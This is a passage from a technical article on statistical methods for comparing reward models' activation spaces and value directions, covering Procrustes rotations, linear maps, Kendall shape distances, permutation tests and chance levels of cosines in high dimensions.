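R = UVᵀ is the only best rotation when no singular value is zero. If a singular value σᵢ is zero, Zᵢᵢ doesn't affect the fit and need not equal 1, so other rotations fit equally well. After centring, n texts span at most n − 1 dimensions, so many singular values are zero when there are fewer texts than dimensions.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted their rotations on 750 claims in models with 3,072 to 8,192 dimensions, and an appendix to their paper works out the consequences. Let r be the number of non-zero singular values. Put the columns of U and V that belong to them in U₁ and V₁, and the remaining columns in U₀ and V₀. The best rotations are then all the matrices

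R = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₀WV₀ᵀ

where W can be any orthogonal matrix of size d − r. With 4,096 dimensions and r = 749, W has 5.6 million free parameters, two-thirds of the 8.4 million in a full rotation. In a smaller example of theirs, four claims lie in a plane within a three-dimensional space, and R can either keep the third axis or flip it without any change in fit.

Software returns one of these solutions without warning, and the choice can greatly change R. For Llama-3B, Ahmad and colleagues measured the distance ‖R − I‖ between the fitted rotation and the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place. The distance averaged 76.5 for the software's default solution, close to the roughly 78.4 expected for a random rotation. It was 38.7 for the solution closest to the identity, which fits the data equally well. Twelve of the 21 default solutions were reflections, close to the half expected by chance.

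The choice between the two solutions made no difference for this purpose. On average, at least 98.3% of a new activation's squared length lay within the span of the fitting texts' activations, and either solution gave about a 0.827 chance of ranking a true claim above a false one.

Fitting R on fewer texts than dimensions can greatly affect comparisons between directions. A mean difference computed from the fitting texts is a combination of their activations, so it lies entirely within their span, but a reward head may lie partly outside it. Heads start out random and may hardly move in training. On average, a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has only 18% of its squared length inside a span of 749 dimensions, and R maps the rest arbitrarily. Two such heads that matched perfectly within the span would have a measured cosine of only about 0.18. It is therefore better to use several times as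 many texts as dimensions. With fewer texts, one can compare only the parts of the heads inside the span and report how much of each head they cover.

### Rotation or any linear map

Dropping the condition that R is orthogonal gives ordinary least squares, with the solution

M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

if XᵀX is invertible. In the example with four texts, M has the rows (0, 1) and (−2, 0). It makes the same quarter turn and also doubles one axis, so it fits all four texts exactly. M has d² free parameters and R has d(d − 1)/2, so M is only about twice as flexible by this count. The main difference is that M can stretch some directions and shrink others, even to nothing.

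A linear map can match almost anything when there are fewer texts than dimensions, so only its performance on new texts counts. Zhou and colleagues fitted maps on about 4,000 translated sentences in models with 768 dimensions, then used them to find each new sentence's translation among the test sentences. A rotation found 88.7% of translations, compared with 81.4% for a linear map with a constant and 80.9% for a small neural network. The success rate without a map was 0.2%. The linear map had a lower squared error than the rotation (0.439 against 0.689). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the linear map reduces the error by rescaling some directions more than others, which distorts the angles used to find translations.

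The difference was larger in Ahmad and colleagues' tests, which had fewer texts than dimensions. With a linear map, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one was 0.786, compared with 0.820 without any correction. Their linear map also penalized large entries, and it set everything outside the span of the fitting texts to zero. Setting that part to zero removed too little of each activation to explain the drop, so the rescaling inside the span probably caused most of it.

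A rotation that succeeds at finding translations may still misplace a particular direction. At the middle layer that Zhou and colleagues analysed in detail, the rotation found at least 92% of translations, yet the misfit was 79% to 93% as long as the target activations. Between 68% and 73% of the squared misfit lay outside the 50 directions along which the target varied most. They argue that misfit does little harm in directions the model doesn't use. Their rotation did carry usable information. When they replaced a German model's activation for one country with an English model's rotated activation for another, the German model usually became more likely to name the other country's capital. However, a reward head may well use directions with little variance, so one should check the fit along the particular direction under study.

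Transformers can rotate their coordinates without changing any output, which is a good theoretical reason to choose a rotation when two models have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights. There is no comparable reason to expect a rotation between reward models built from different base models, so it makes sense to fit both kinds of map and compare them on new texts.

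### Carrying directions and readouts across

When a map takes each activation x to xM, a displacement v becomes vM and a readout w becomes M⁻¹w. (These are the earlier rules for a change of coordinates, written for activations as rows, with A = Mᵀ.)

In the example with four texts, take the vector (1, 1) in model A. The linear map takes it to (−2, 1) if it is a displacement and to (−0.5, 1) if it is a readout, and these are 37 degrees apart. The rotation takes it to (−1, 1) in both cases. The two rules agree for every vector only if M⁻¹ = Mᵀ, meaning M is orthogonal. An overall scale factor doesn't change the angles. Moving a reward head with the rule for displacements therefore gives the right answer with a rotation and usually a wrong one with any other map.

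If the models have different widths, M has no inverse. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* by fitting two maps at once, one in each direction, with a penalty that pushes them to undo each other. To use a readout from the small model on the large one, they map the large model's activations into the small model's space and apply the readout there. They use the other map to carry displacements from the small model to the large one. Transferring a sparse autoencoder requires both maps, because the vectors that detect features are readouts and the dictionary directions are displacements.

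Chen and colleagues trained probes on the language model Pythia-70m and applied them to mapped activations from Pythia-160m. The probes' average accuracy over eight data sets was close to that of probes trained on the larger model. Whole dictionaries transferred less well, leaving between 21% and 42% of the variance in the activations unexplained when moved from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B. A transferred dictionary can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has.

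### Why the angle between two mapped heads adds so little

Suppose an analyst fits the least-squares map M from model A to model B and wants to compare their reward heads, w_A and w_B. Let a = Xw_A and b = Yw_B be the two models' centred scores on the texts. Reading a mapped activation xM with B's head gives xMw_B, so in A's space B's head becomes

u = Mw_B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀYw_B = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀb.

This is the standard formula for a linear regression of B's score on A's activations. So u is the readout of A's activations that best predicts B's score, and computing it requires no information about B except its scores.

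To compare u with w_A, it makes sense to give more weight to directions along which activations vary more. With Σ as the covariance matrix of A's activations, the data-weighted cosine is

cos_Σ(w_A, u) = w_AᵀΣu / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × uᵀΣu).

This is the correlation between the scores that the two readouts produce on the texts. The readout w_A produces a, and u produces b̂, the regression's prediction of b. The prediction error, b − b̂, is uncorrelated with every column of X and therefore with a, which gives

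Cov(a, b̂) = Cov(a, b).

Let R² be the share of the variance of b that the regression predicts (the usual R², unrelated to the rotation R). Then Var(b̂) = R² × Var(b), and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

cos_Σ(w_A, u) = corr(a, b) / √R².

If two models' scores correlate at 0.80 and A's activations predict 90% of the variance in B's score (R² = 0.90), the cosine is 0.84. Computing the correlation requires no access to either model's internals, and computing R² requires access only to A's. Perversely, the formula gives a higher cosine when A's activations predict B's score less well. If they predict only 64% of the variance and the scores still correlate at 0.80, the cosine is exactly 1. This happens because the map discards the part of B's score that A's activations can't predict, and the cosine is computed on what remains.

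When there are fewer texts than dimensions, the regression usually fits perfectly, and the cosine then equals the correlation. This equality is exact only on the texts used for fitting, and a penalty in the regression makes it approximate even on those texts.

An ordinary cosine, without the weights, can differ from the correlation between the scores even when the fit is perfect. In the example with four texts, let w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (0, 1). The fit is perfect, so the data-weighted cosine equals the correlation, 0.89, but the ordinary cosine is 0.71. Stretching A's coordinates also changes the ordinary cosine, which can depend heavily on directions in which activations hardly vary and the regression can barely determine u.

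Using a rotation as the map avoids tuning it to B's score, but the benefit is limited. B's head becomes Rw_B in A's space, and its data-weighted cosine with w_A is the correlation between a and XRw_B. If the rotation fits well along B's head, XRw_B is close to b, so the cosine is again close to the correlation between the scores. If it fits badly, the cosine mixes disagreement between the heads with errors in the map.

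Comparing a single pair of reward heads reveals no more than the models' scores do. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several standard measures of similarity between networks amount to the average agreement between the best linear readouts over a range of tasks. A pair of reward heads covers only one task. Learning more requires comparing many directions at once or changing the activations directly and testing the effect.

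### One rotation between separately trained models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the most ambitious claims for rotation, based on comparisons of models that differed only in their random starting weights. The smaller models were toy transformers, with about 104,000 parameters and 64 dimensions, that read strings of brackets and output each bracket's type, the depth of nesting and whether the string was still valid. Five of them shared the same frozen input and output weights, and another five each learned their own. The larger models were nine copies of Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 512 dimensions, each trained from a different random start.

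McCann trained sparse autoencoders on one model, applied them to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. In the toy models with shared weights, it was negative everywhere past the input. In the Pythia models, its average ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third layer onward. McCann then fitted a single Procrustes rotation for each pair of models at each layer and rotated the activations before applying the autoencoder. Explained variance rose to 0.976–0.990 in the toy models with shared weights, 0.965–0.987 in those without, and 0.85–0.99 in Pythia.

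The recovery is weak evidence that the rotation maps each text to the right place. In the toy models, McCann also gave the autoencoder random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the original activations, and it explained 94% to 98% of their variance. A rotation could therefore score nearly as well by matching only the main axes of the two sets of activations.

A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models from 0.01–0.07, depending on the layer, to 0.25–0.44, with 15–51% of features exceeding 0.5. In the toy models with shared weights, the correlation rose to 0.27–0.74, compared with at least 0.96 within a single model. McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between models, but the Pythia correlations suggest that much of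 what individual features respond to still differs between models.

The roles of the models' components also matched only partly. McCann used the original toy model to predict the effect of removing each of ten components in the other models, and the predictions correlated at 0.52 to 0.69 with the measured effects.

One result is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann trained a separate dictionary on each model and found that, before any rotation, at least 98% of the features at most internal layers matched a feature in the other model's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5. In Pythia, the best matches had an average cosine above 0.9. McCann takes this to mean that the dictionary directions agree and only the detecting vectors fail. But a random rotation between two models should rotate the dictionary directions too, and among thousands of unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the best match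 would rarely have a cosine above 0.2.

Even dictionaries for the same model usually agree less than McCann's do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on one part of Llama 3 8B with different random starts and found that only 30% of the features were shared. McCann's cosines may be high because all the dictionaries started from the same random weights and many entries barely moved during training. Comparing the finished entries with their starting values would test this.

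McCann also tried steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann computed each direction as a mean difference in one model and added it to the others without rotating it. In the toy models with shared weights, a direction for nesting depth worked about as well in the other models as in its own. A direction for validity needed about four times the dose. A third direction, for closing brackets, had no effect in its own model at a low dose but lowered accuracy in the others.

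McCann tested directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in Pythia models. All three changed the outputs of other models 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence used for Pythia measures only how much the output probabilities change, not in which direction. A vector in the wrong coordinates may just disturb the model. The next step would be to rotate the steering directions first. McCann's online summary, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), lists an improvement from this rotation as a prediction, not a result.

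### How random is the rotation?

McCann claims that the rotation R between two models is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. In Pythia, R's distance from the identity, ‖R − I‖, averaged 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give about 32.00. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on the unit circle, and R's were spread around it as evenly as those of random rotations. A test for a difference between the two distributions gave p = 1.000.

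These tests can't establish that the rotation is random, because a completely regular matrix can pass them. The matrix that moves every coordinate one place along and the last to the front is exactly 32 from the identity, and its eigenvalues are perfectly evenly spaced. McCann checked that R is not close to a matrix that merely reorders coordinates, but the same regular matrix written in different axes would pass that check too. The p-value is also valid only if the eigenvalues are independent, but they repel one another, so they are spread more evenly than independent values would be. Independent samples of the sizes McCann used would typically differ by about 0.013 on the test's scale, but the measured difference was 0.0027.

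Some of the apparent randomness could also come from directions that the data barely determine. This effect can be strong: Ahmad and colleagues' default rotations looked almost random, while equally good ones were only half as far from the identity. McCann's case is less extreme, because the Pythia activations came from 256 sequences of 256 tokens, which is far more tokens than the 512 dimensions, so the best rotation is probably unique. But R = UVᵀ drops the singular values, so a direction with almost no correlation between the models counts as much in R as the most correlated one. By an entropy-based count, activations in Zhou and colleagues' models effectively used only 43 to 67 of 768 directions. If Pythia is similar, the data may determine a few dozen directions well while noise largely determines the rest, and R would still look random on both tests.

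The Pythia results hint at this. Just before the first layer, the activations have what McCann calls "extremely low-rank" structure, so they determine R in only a few directions. Yet the rotations fitted there pass the eigenvalue test as easily as those from every other layer, so the test evidently doesn't distinguish a well-determined rotation from a mostly arbitrary one.

Another of McCann's results suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. Between an early and a late checkpoint of the same Pythia model, the distance from the identity was 16.81, about half the random value, so the procedure can detect shared coordinates in at least this one comparison. Independent models probably don't share coordinates. Their random starting weights favour no particular direction, so a random rotation between them would be unsurprising, although optimisers such as AdamW, which McCann used for the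 toy models, do treat each coordinate separately. Such a rotation would reflect the models' starting points and wouldn't show whether they had learned the same features.

Fitting R separately on two halves of the texts would show how much of R the data determine. Directions that both fits map to nearly the same place are well determined, and only these can be used to compare two reward models.

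## Comparing whole sets of directions with Kendall's shape spaces

Rotating a reward model's activation space doesn't change the angles between its value directions, so an analyst can compare whole sets of directions from two models without first mapping one space onto the other. The statistician David Kendall worked out the geometry for such comparisons in *Shape Manifolds, Procrustean Metrics, and Complex Projective Spaces* (1984), and researchers have since adapted it to neural networks. However, two sets of three or four directions in thousands of dimensions usually fit each other well, whatever the directions mean. A small distance between two models is therefore weak evidence until the analyst compares it with the distances for mismatched labels.

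### From labelled points to a shape

A matrix with k rows and m columns can represent k labelled points in m dimensions, with one point per row. The labels show which points correspond between sets, so corner 1 of one triangle goes with corner 1 of another. The shape of a set is what remains after removing position, size and orientation, and the lecture notes *Shape Space and Distances* remove these one at a time.

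Centring and scaling the matrix, as before a Procrustes fit, remove position and size. The squared entries then add up to 1, so the whole set of points corresponds to a single point on a sphere of radius 1, in a space with one axis per entry. Kendall called this point the pre-shape because rotation has not yet been removed. All rotated versions of a pre-shape count as the same shape, and the shape space is the set of all shapes.

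To get a distance between two shapes, one rotates one pre-shape as close as possible to the other and measures what separates them. Call the pre-shapes X and Y, and let s be the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The smallest squared misfit from the Procrustes problem is then 2 − 2s, since both matrices have size 1. If reflections are allowed as well as rotations, this gives three common distances:

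- The Riemannian distance, ρ = arccos(s), is the angle between the two pre-shapes, or the length of the shortest arc between them on the sphere.
- The partial Procrustes distance, √(2 − 2s) = 2 sin(ρ/2), is the length of the straight line between them.
- The full Procrustes distance, √(1 − s²) = sin ρ, is the length of that line after rescaling one pre-shape for the best fit. Rescaling by β makes the squared misfit 1 − 2βs + β², which is smallest at β = s.

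In the earlier example with four texts, the singular values were 8 and 4 and the squared sizes were 10 and 16. So s = 12/√160 = 0.949, and ρ is 18.4 degrees, or 0.322 radians. The partial distance is 0.320 and the full distance is 0.316. The three measures differ noticeably only for very different shapes, where ρ can reach 1.57, the partial distance 1.41 and the full distance 1. The angle ρ is the easiest to interpret.

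### The sphere of triangles

Triangles in the plane are the one interesting case that is easy to picture. Three points have six coordinates. Removing position takes away two dimensions, and removing size and orientation takes away one each, so two remain. The shape space is the surface of a sphere of radius ½, where ρ is the distance between two shapes along the surface and the full Procrustes distance is the length of the straight line between them through the interior.

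If the equilateral triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3 in anticlockwise order is at the north pole, its mirror image, with the corners in clockwise order, is at the south pole. The triangles on the equator are flat, with all three corners on one line. From the north pole to the equator, the equilateral triangle gradually flattens, and south of the equator the corners are in clockwise order.

The two poles are 90 degrees apart in ρ, the largest possible distance, because Kendall's definition permits rotations but not reflections. For these two triangles, both singular values of XᵀY are ½. With only rotations allowed, the smallest singular value is subtracted rather than added when the determinant of XᵀY is negative, as it is here, so s = ½ − ½ = 0. If reflections were also allowed, s would be ½ + ½ = 1, so the distance would be zero and the southern hemisphere would fold onto the northern one.

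Excluding reflections matters only if the points span the space they are in. Flipping over a paper triangle turns it into its mirror image, and the flip is a rotation in three dimensions. Four directions in a 4,096-dimensional activation space leave thousands of other dimensions to rotate through, so excluding reflections changes nothing. It can change the result when there are more texts than dimensions. Researchers who study neural networks normally allow reflections, because swapping two coordinates is a reflection and the order of a network's coordinates is arbitrary.

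### Shape distances for neural networks

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, applied this geometry to neural networks. Each row of the matrix is a network's response to one input, and the analyst chooses which transformations to ignore. The strictest option ignores only the order of the neurons, while the standard one ignores rotations and reflections. A third option first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which makes the comparison ignore any invertible linear map. A setting between 0 and 1 moves gradually from that option to plain rotation.

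Their proofs require the permitted transformations to preserve distances and to form a group, meaning that one can undo any of them or chain two together without leaving the permitted set. The distance between two models is then the same in both directions, unlike the fit of a linear regression, which changes when the models swap roles. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to B is never more than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. This holds because rotating A onto C and then C onto B is one permitted way of rotating A onto B, and the best way can't be worse.

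Similarity scores don't automatically have this property. Suppose A and C are 10 degrees apart, C and B are 10 degrees apart, and A and B are 20 degrees apart. The commonly used dissimilarity 1 − s is 0.015 for each 10-degree step and 0.060 between A and B, twice the sum of the two steps. Williams and colleagues found that with 1 − s, such violations affected 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks at the first layer. Taking the arccosine of s removes them all.

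Having a true metric matters little when comparing two reward models but a good deal when comparing fifty, because many clustering methods rely on the triangle inequality. With a true metric, an analyst can test whether reward models group by base model or by preference data, and be sure that two models close to a third are also close to each other. Williams and colleagues placed 2,000 image networks as points in an ordinary flat space, and about 20 dimensions were enough to reproduce 95% of the distances to within 10%. The networks' positions also predicted their accuracy moderately well, even at the first layer. Williams and colleagues caution, though, that the geometry of activations may be only loosely tied to how a network computes.

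### Texts as points

The direct way to apply this to reward models is to use the activations for n texts as the points. The distance then measures how differently the two models arrange the texts. Much of that arrangement reflects topic, language and style, so two reward models could be close in shape and still treat quality quite differently. Using only answers to a single prompt would remove some of these effects.

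The number of texts also matters. With too few inputs, the rotation overfits and the networks look more alike than they are. When Williams and colleagues compared whole layers of image networks in one test, the measured distance was still rising at 10,000 images. Allowing a wider set of transformations requires more inputs.

Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment (CKA) are two popular measures that avoid fitting a rotation. Both start from the n × n table of similarities between texts within each model, then compare the tables. Linear CKA uses the sum of the squared singular values of XᵀY, while the shape distance uses the sum of the singular values themselves, so the largest singular values dominate CKA. For the example with four texts, CKA is 0.86 and s is 0.95. This difference on the same data is a reason not to compare similarity scores from studies that used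 different measures.

### Value directions as points

The points can also be the value directions. For each model, an analyst computes one direction per value, such as helpfulness or correctness, scales each direction to length 1, and uses the directions as the rows of a k × d matrix, where k is the number of directions and d is the model's width.

Centring is a mistake here because it discards the directions' position relative to the origin, which means "no change in the activation". For example, three directions with pairwise cosines of 0.9 and three with pairwise cosines of 0.1 both have tips that form an equilateral triangle, so the two sets become identical after centring and scaling. Williams and colleagues note that their framework doesn't strictly require centring, so one can leave it out.

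The distance then depends only on the cosines within each model. Let G_A be the k × k table of cosines in model A, factor it as G_A = L_A L_Aᵀ, and do the same for B. Then

s = (sum of the singular values of L_AᵀL_B) / k

where the division by k accounts for the size of the two sets. Nothing in this formula refers to the models' coordinates, and the models can have different widths. No map between activation spaces is needed, so errors in fitting one can't affect the result.

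Suppose that in model A the cosine between helpfulness and correctness is 0.9, between helpfulness and safety 0.6, and between correctness and safety 0.5. Three dimensions are enough to draw this:

| Direction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Correctness | (0.9, 0.436, 0) | (0, −0.9, 0.436) |
| Safety | (0.6, −0.092, 0.795) | (−0.795, −0.6, −0.092) |

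The cosines between directions within model B are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the same as within model A. The two tables are therefore identical, so s = 1 and ρ = 0, and a single rotation takes all three directions in A to their counterparts in B. This match is hidden if each direction in A is compared only with its counterpart in B, because those cosines are 0, −0.39 and −0.49, which look like no agreement or even opposition.

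The cosines depend on how the coordinates are scaled, so an analyst has to take activations from both models before any learned rescaling that precedes the reward head, or from both after it. The directions also have to be the same kind in both models, either displacements or readouts.

### Why a few directions nearly always fit

A rotation can take any set of four perpendicular directions exactly onto any other such set. Unrelated directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, so a rotation can almost align them too. For four random directions in each of two 4,096-dimensional spaces, the cosines within each space are typically about 0.016 in absolute value, which gives an s of about 0.9998 and a ρ of around 1 degree. Two models with nothing in common could therefore appear to agree almost perfectly on directions labelled "helpfulness", "safety", "correctness" and "verbosity".

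Noise makes this worse because independent errors in estimating two directions lower the cosine between them, so poorly estimated directions look closer to perpendicular than they are. Two models can therefore seem to agree more closely because the analyst used too few texts. Checking each direction on split halves of the texts beforehand would reveal the problem.

ρ can also be misleadingly small when the directions within each model are all similar to one another. If every pair of four directions has a cosine of 0.7 in one model and 0.6 in the other, ρ is only 5 degrees. Even a set of four directions with pairwise cosines of 0.7 is just 32 degrees from a set of four perpendicular ones, on a scale that runs to 90. The similar directions could share something quite general, such as a component that separates good answers from bad ones of every kind. A small ρ would then reflect that component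 and wouldn't show whether helpfulness is closer to correctness than to safety in both models.

### Permuting the labels

A permutation test addresses both problems. The analyst keeps model A's labels fixed, reassigns model B's labels in every possible way, and computes ρ each time. If helpfulness in A corresponds to helpfulness in B, the true labelling should fit better than nearly all the others. The p-value is the share of all labellings, including the true one, that fit at least as well as the true one. Perpendicular directions and directions with equal cosines fit equally well under every labelling, so p = 1 in both cases.

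The three-direction example has six labellings:

| Labels exchanged in model B | s | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0° |
| Helpfulness and correctness | 0.996 | 5.3° |
| Correctness and safety | 0.966 | 15.1° |
| All three, in either order | 0.947 | 18.8° |
| Helpfulness and safety | 0.932 | 21.3° |

(The fourth row covers two labellings.) The worst labelling still scores 0.93, which would look impressive on its own. Swapping helpfulness and correctness barely changes the score, because their directions are nearly the same and make similar angles with safety.

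The true labelling fits perfectly, but the p-value is 1/6 because only six labellings exist. Four directions allow 24 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042, and reaching it requires the true labelling to fit better than all 23 others. A single tie raises p to 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. An analyst who runs the test at two layers and reports the better result needs p below 0.025 to keep the same error rate, which is impossible with four directions. Five directions allow 120 labellings and six allow 720, so adding one or two well-chosen qualities helps more than estimating the original four more precisely.

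The test also has a narrow meaning. A low p-value shows that the labels correspond, but the correspondence need not come from learning human preferences. If the texts used for helpfulness and correctness resemble each other, almost any language model will put those two directions close together. Running the same test on the base models, which have had no training as reward models, would show how much of the arrangement was there already. (Shuffling the texts instead of the labels tests whether two models arrange texts alike. Williams and colleagues shuffled inputs in this way to get a baseline for their flat-space embeddings.)

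### Four quality directions in Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf computed the six pairwise cosines among directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in each of two public reward models. The cosines range from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork (angles of about 58 to 23 degrees) and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM (about 70 to 17 degrees).

These directions are far from perpendicular, so the concern here is a component they all share, not the near-perfect fit of random directions. By default, Nadaf's library computes each direction as an average difference between preferred and rejected answers at the last layer. Anything preferred answers share across all four categories, such as activations that lead to a higher score, will raise all six cosines. Two reward models could both have high cosines for this reason alone.

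Nadaf publishes only the smallest and largest cosine for each model, without saying which pairs they belong to. That is not enough to compute s or to permute the labels. If the closest pair were the same in both models, it would be mild evidence of a shared arrangement, since this happens one time in six by chance. Publishing the two full tables, twelve numbers in total, would make the whole test possible.

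The method is also uncertain for ArmoRM. The library can take directions either from activations or from the rows of the model's 19-objective head, which are readouts, and Nadaf doesn't specify which produced the cosines. If they came from the head, the two ranges describe different kinds of object and aren't comparable.

### An average shape for many models

With more than two models, one can compute an average shape and measure how far each model is from it. The standard method is generalized Procrustes analysis. It starts with one model's matrix as the target and rotates all the others to fit it. The average of the rotated matrices, rescaled to size 1, becomes the new target, and the procedure repeats until the target stops changing. The aim is to find the rotations T₁, T₂, … and the consensus J that minimise

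‖X₁T₁ − J‖² + ‖X₂T₂ − J‖² + …

In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) applied this to four large vision models with different training objectives. They ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through each model, padded the narrower models' activations with zeros and computed the consensus. They then measured how far the models' rotated activations for each image were from the consensus. For images on which the vision models agreed, their representations were also more similar to language models' representations of the captions, in some cases twice as similar as for images on which the vision models disagreed.

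For reward models, the same distances could be computed with answers as the points, which would show which answers the models represent most differently. If the points were value directions instead, the distances could show, for example, that a group of models agrees about helpfulness and correctness but that the safety direction is at a different angle in each.

Each model is compared with a consensus that includes it, which makes disagreement look smaller. Suppose models A and B have the arrangement from the worked example, and model C has it with helpfulness and safety swapped, 21 degrees away. The consensus of all three lies about 7 degrees from A and B and 14 degrees from C. If C is left out of the consensus, its distance is the full 21 degrees. Hosseini and colleagues similarly computed the consensus from three vision models and rotated the fourth to fit it. The more the three disagreed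 about an image, the farther the fourth tended to be from their consensus, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. So the disagreement depended partly on the images, though most of it was specific to the models.

Adding models also lowers the smallest p-value the permutation test can give. With three models and four directions, the analyst can permute the labels independently in two models, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations and a minimum p-value of 0.0017. But a low p-value doesn't require all three models to agree. If two share a base model and have identical arrangements, while the third is unrelated to both, the p-value will typically still be around 0.02. It is therefore best to use reward models built on different base models and to report the distance for each pair alongside the joint test.

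## How large an angle or cosine chance produces in high dimensions

In three dimensions, two randomly chosen directions can be at almost any angle. In the 4,096 dimensions of a typical reward model, they are usually within two degrees of a right angle if all directions are equally likely, so even a cosine of 0.05 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Directions computed from activations are not spread evenly over the whole space, so a fairer null distribution of cosines can be ten or twenty times as wide.

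### Two random directions

Let u and v be unit vectors in d dimensions, with v equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change their cosine, so we can assume u lies along the first axis. The cosine is then v's first coordinate, t.

To find how often each value of t occurs, slice the unit sphere at right angles to u. In three dimensions, the slice at height t is a circle of radius √(1 − t²). In d dimensions it is a sphere with the same radius, and its size is proportional to that radius to the power d − 2. The surface also slants there, so a slice of thickness dt covers a width of dt/√(1 − t²). Multiplying the two gives

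density of t ∝ (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2)

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the constant that makes this a probability density, Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2)), and proves that the distribution of the suitably scaled angles approaches a normal distribution as d grows. The mean of t is 0 because t and −t are equally likely. The d squared coordinates of v add up to 1 and all have the same average, so t has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

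| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Two-sided 5% cutoff | Middle 95% of angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.950 | 18° to 162° |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.196 | 79° to 101° |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 88.2° to 91.8° |

With d = 3 the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. With d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, and chance produces one that large less than once in a billion tries.

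Researchers often use this null to set a threshold. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares directions for the same concept computed from text and from images, and counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses a threshold of 3/√d, which is 0.108 for its 768 dimensions.

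The derivation requires only one of the two directions to be uniformly random. The cosine between a randomly initialized reward head and any direction chosen independently of it therefore follows this null distribution, even if the activations are spread unevenly. After training, usually neither direction is uniformly random, so the null distribution no longer applies.

### Activations use few of their dimensions

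Suppose instead that u and v are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, the covariance of the activations. Measured along the principal axes, the coordinates have variances λ₁, λ₂, and so on. The dot product u·v is a sum of terms uᵢvᵢ, each with mean zero and variance λᵢ², so its variance is the sum of the λᵢ², or tr(Σ²). The squared length of each vector averages the sum of the λᵢ, or tr Σ. Dividing gives

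variance of the cosine ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1 / (effective dimension)

*Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a quantum-computing paper, derives this formula in an appendix. It notes that the formula requires the squared lengths to be close to their average, as they are when the effective dimension is large.

If the activations vary equally along 50 axes and not at all along the others, the effective dimension is 50 and the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.141, whether the model has 100 dimensions or 4,096. A single strong axis can lower the effective dimension nearly as much. If one axis has a variance of 400 and the other 4,095 have a variance of 1 each, the strong axis has only 9% of the total variance, but the effective dimension falls from 4,096 to about 123. Large cosines are then also more common than under a normal distribution with the same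 variance, so simulating the null distribution is safer than converting standard deviations into a p-value.

Measurements suggest that language model activations have far fewer effective dimensions than the model's width. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) removed the direction of the predicted token from each activation and split the remainder into three parts in order of variance. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, the parts had about 4, 10 and 40 effective dimensions. Models twice as wide had similar values.

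These numbers depend heavily on the texts. Guda's 224 prompts were 14 questions, each worded 16 ways. On 96 varied story openings, the first part rose from about 4 to 9. Small samples also lower the estimate. With 224 texts, activations spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions would appear to have an effective dimension of about 212. The value of 40 is well below 212, so the concentration is real, but more varied texts would probably give higher values.

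The effective dimension also varies by layer. In GPT-2-sized models, which have 768 dimensions, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found an effective dimension of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more in the last layer, where a reward head would take its input. A chance baseline computed at one layer may therefore be badly wrong for another.

One can also measure the spread of cosines between concept directions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed directions for 500 concepts in a Gemma model with 5,376 dimensions. Their pairwise cosines had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281, about 20 times the 0.014 expected for uniformly random directions. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) suggests reading the inverse of such a variance as an effective dimension, which here is about 13. If the cosines are roughly normal,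 more than nine in ten pairs would exceed the 2/√d threshold. Some of the 500 concepts are related, so this spread is probably somewhat wider than a true null. Even so, a cosine above the usual threshold is very weak evidence that two concepts in this model are related.

### Choosing the null

The right null depends on which direction one treats as random. An analyst who asks whether a concept direction is unusually close to a given head should keep the head fixed and randomise the concept. The quantum-computing paper also covers two directions with different covariances, and for a fixed head scaled to length 1, ŵ, its formula becomes

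variance of the cosine ≈ ŵᵀΣŵ / tr Σ

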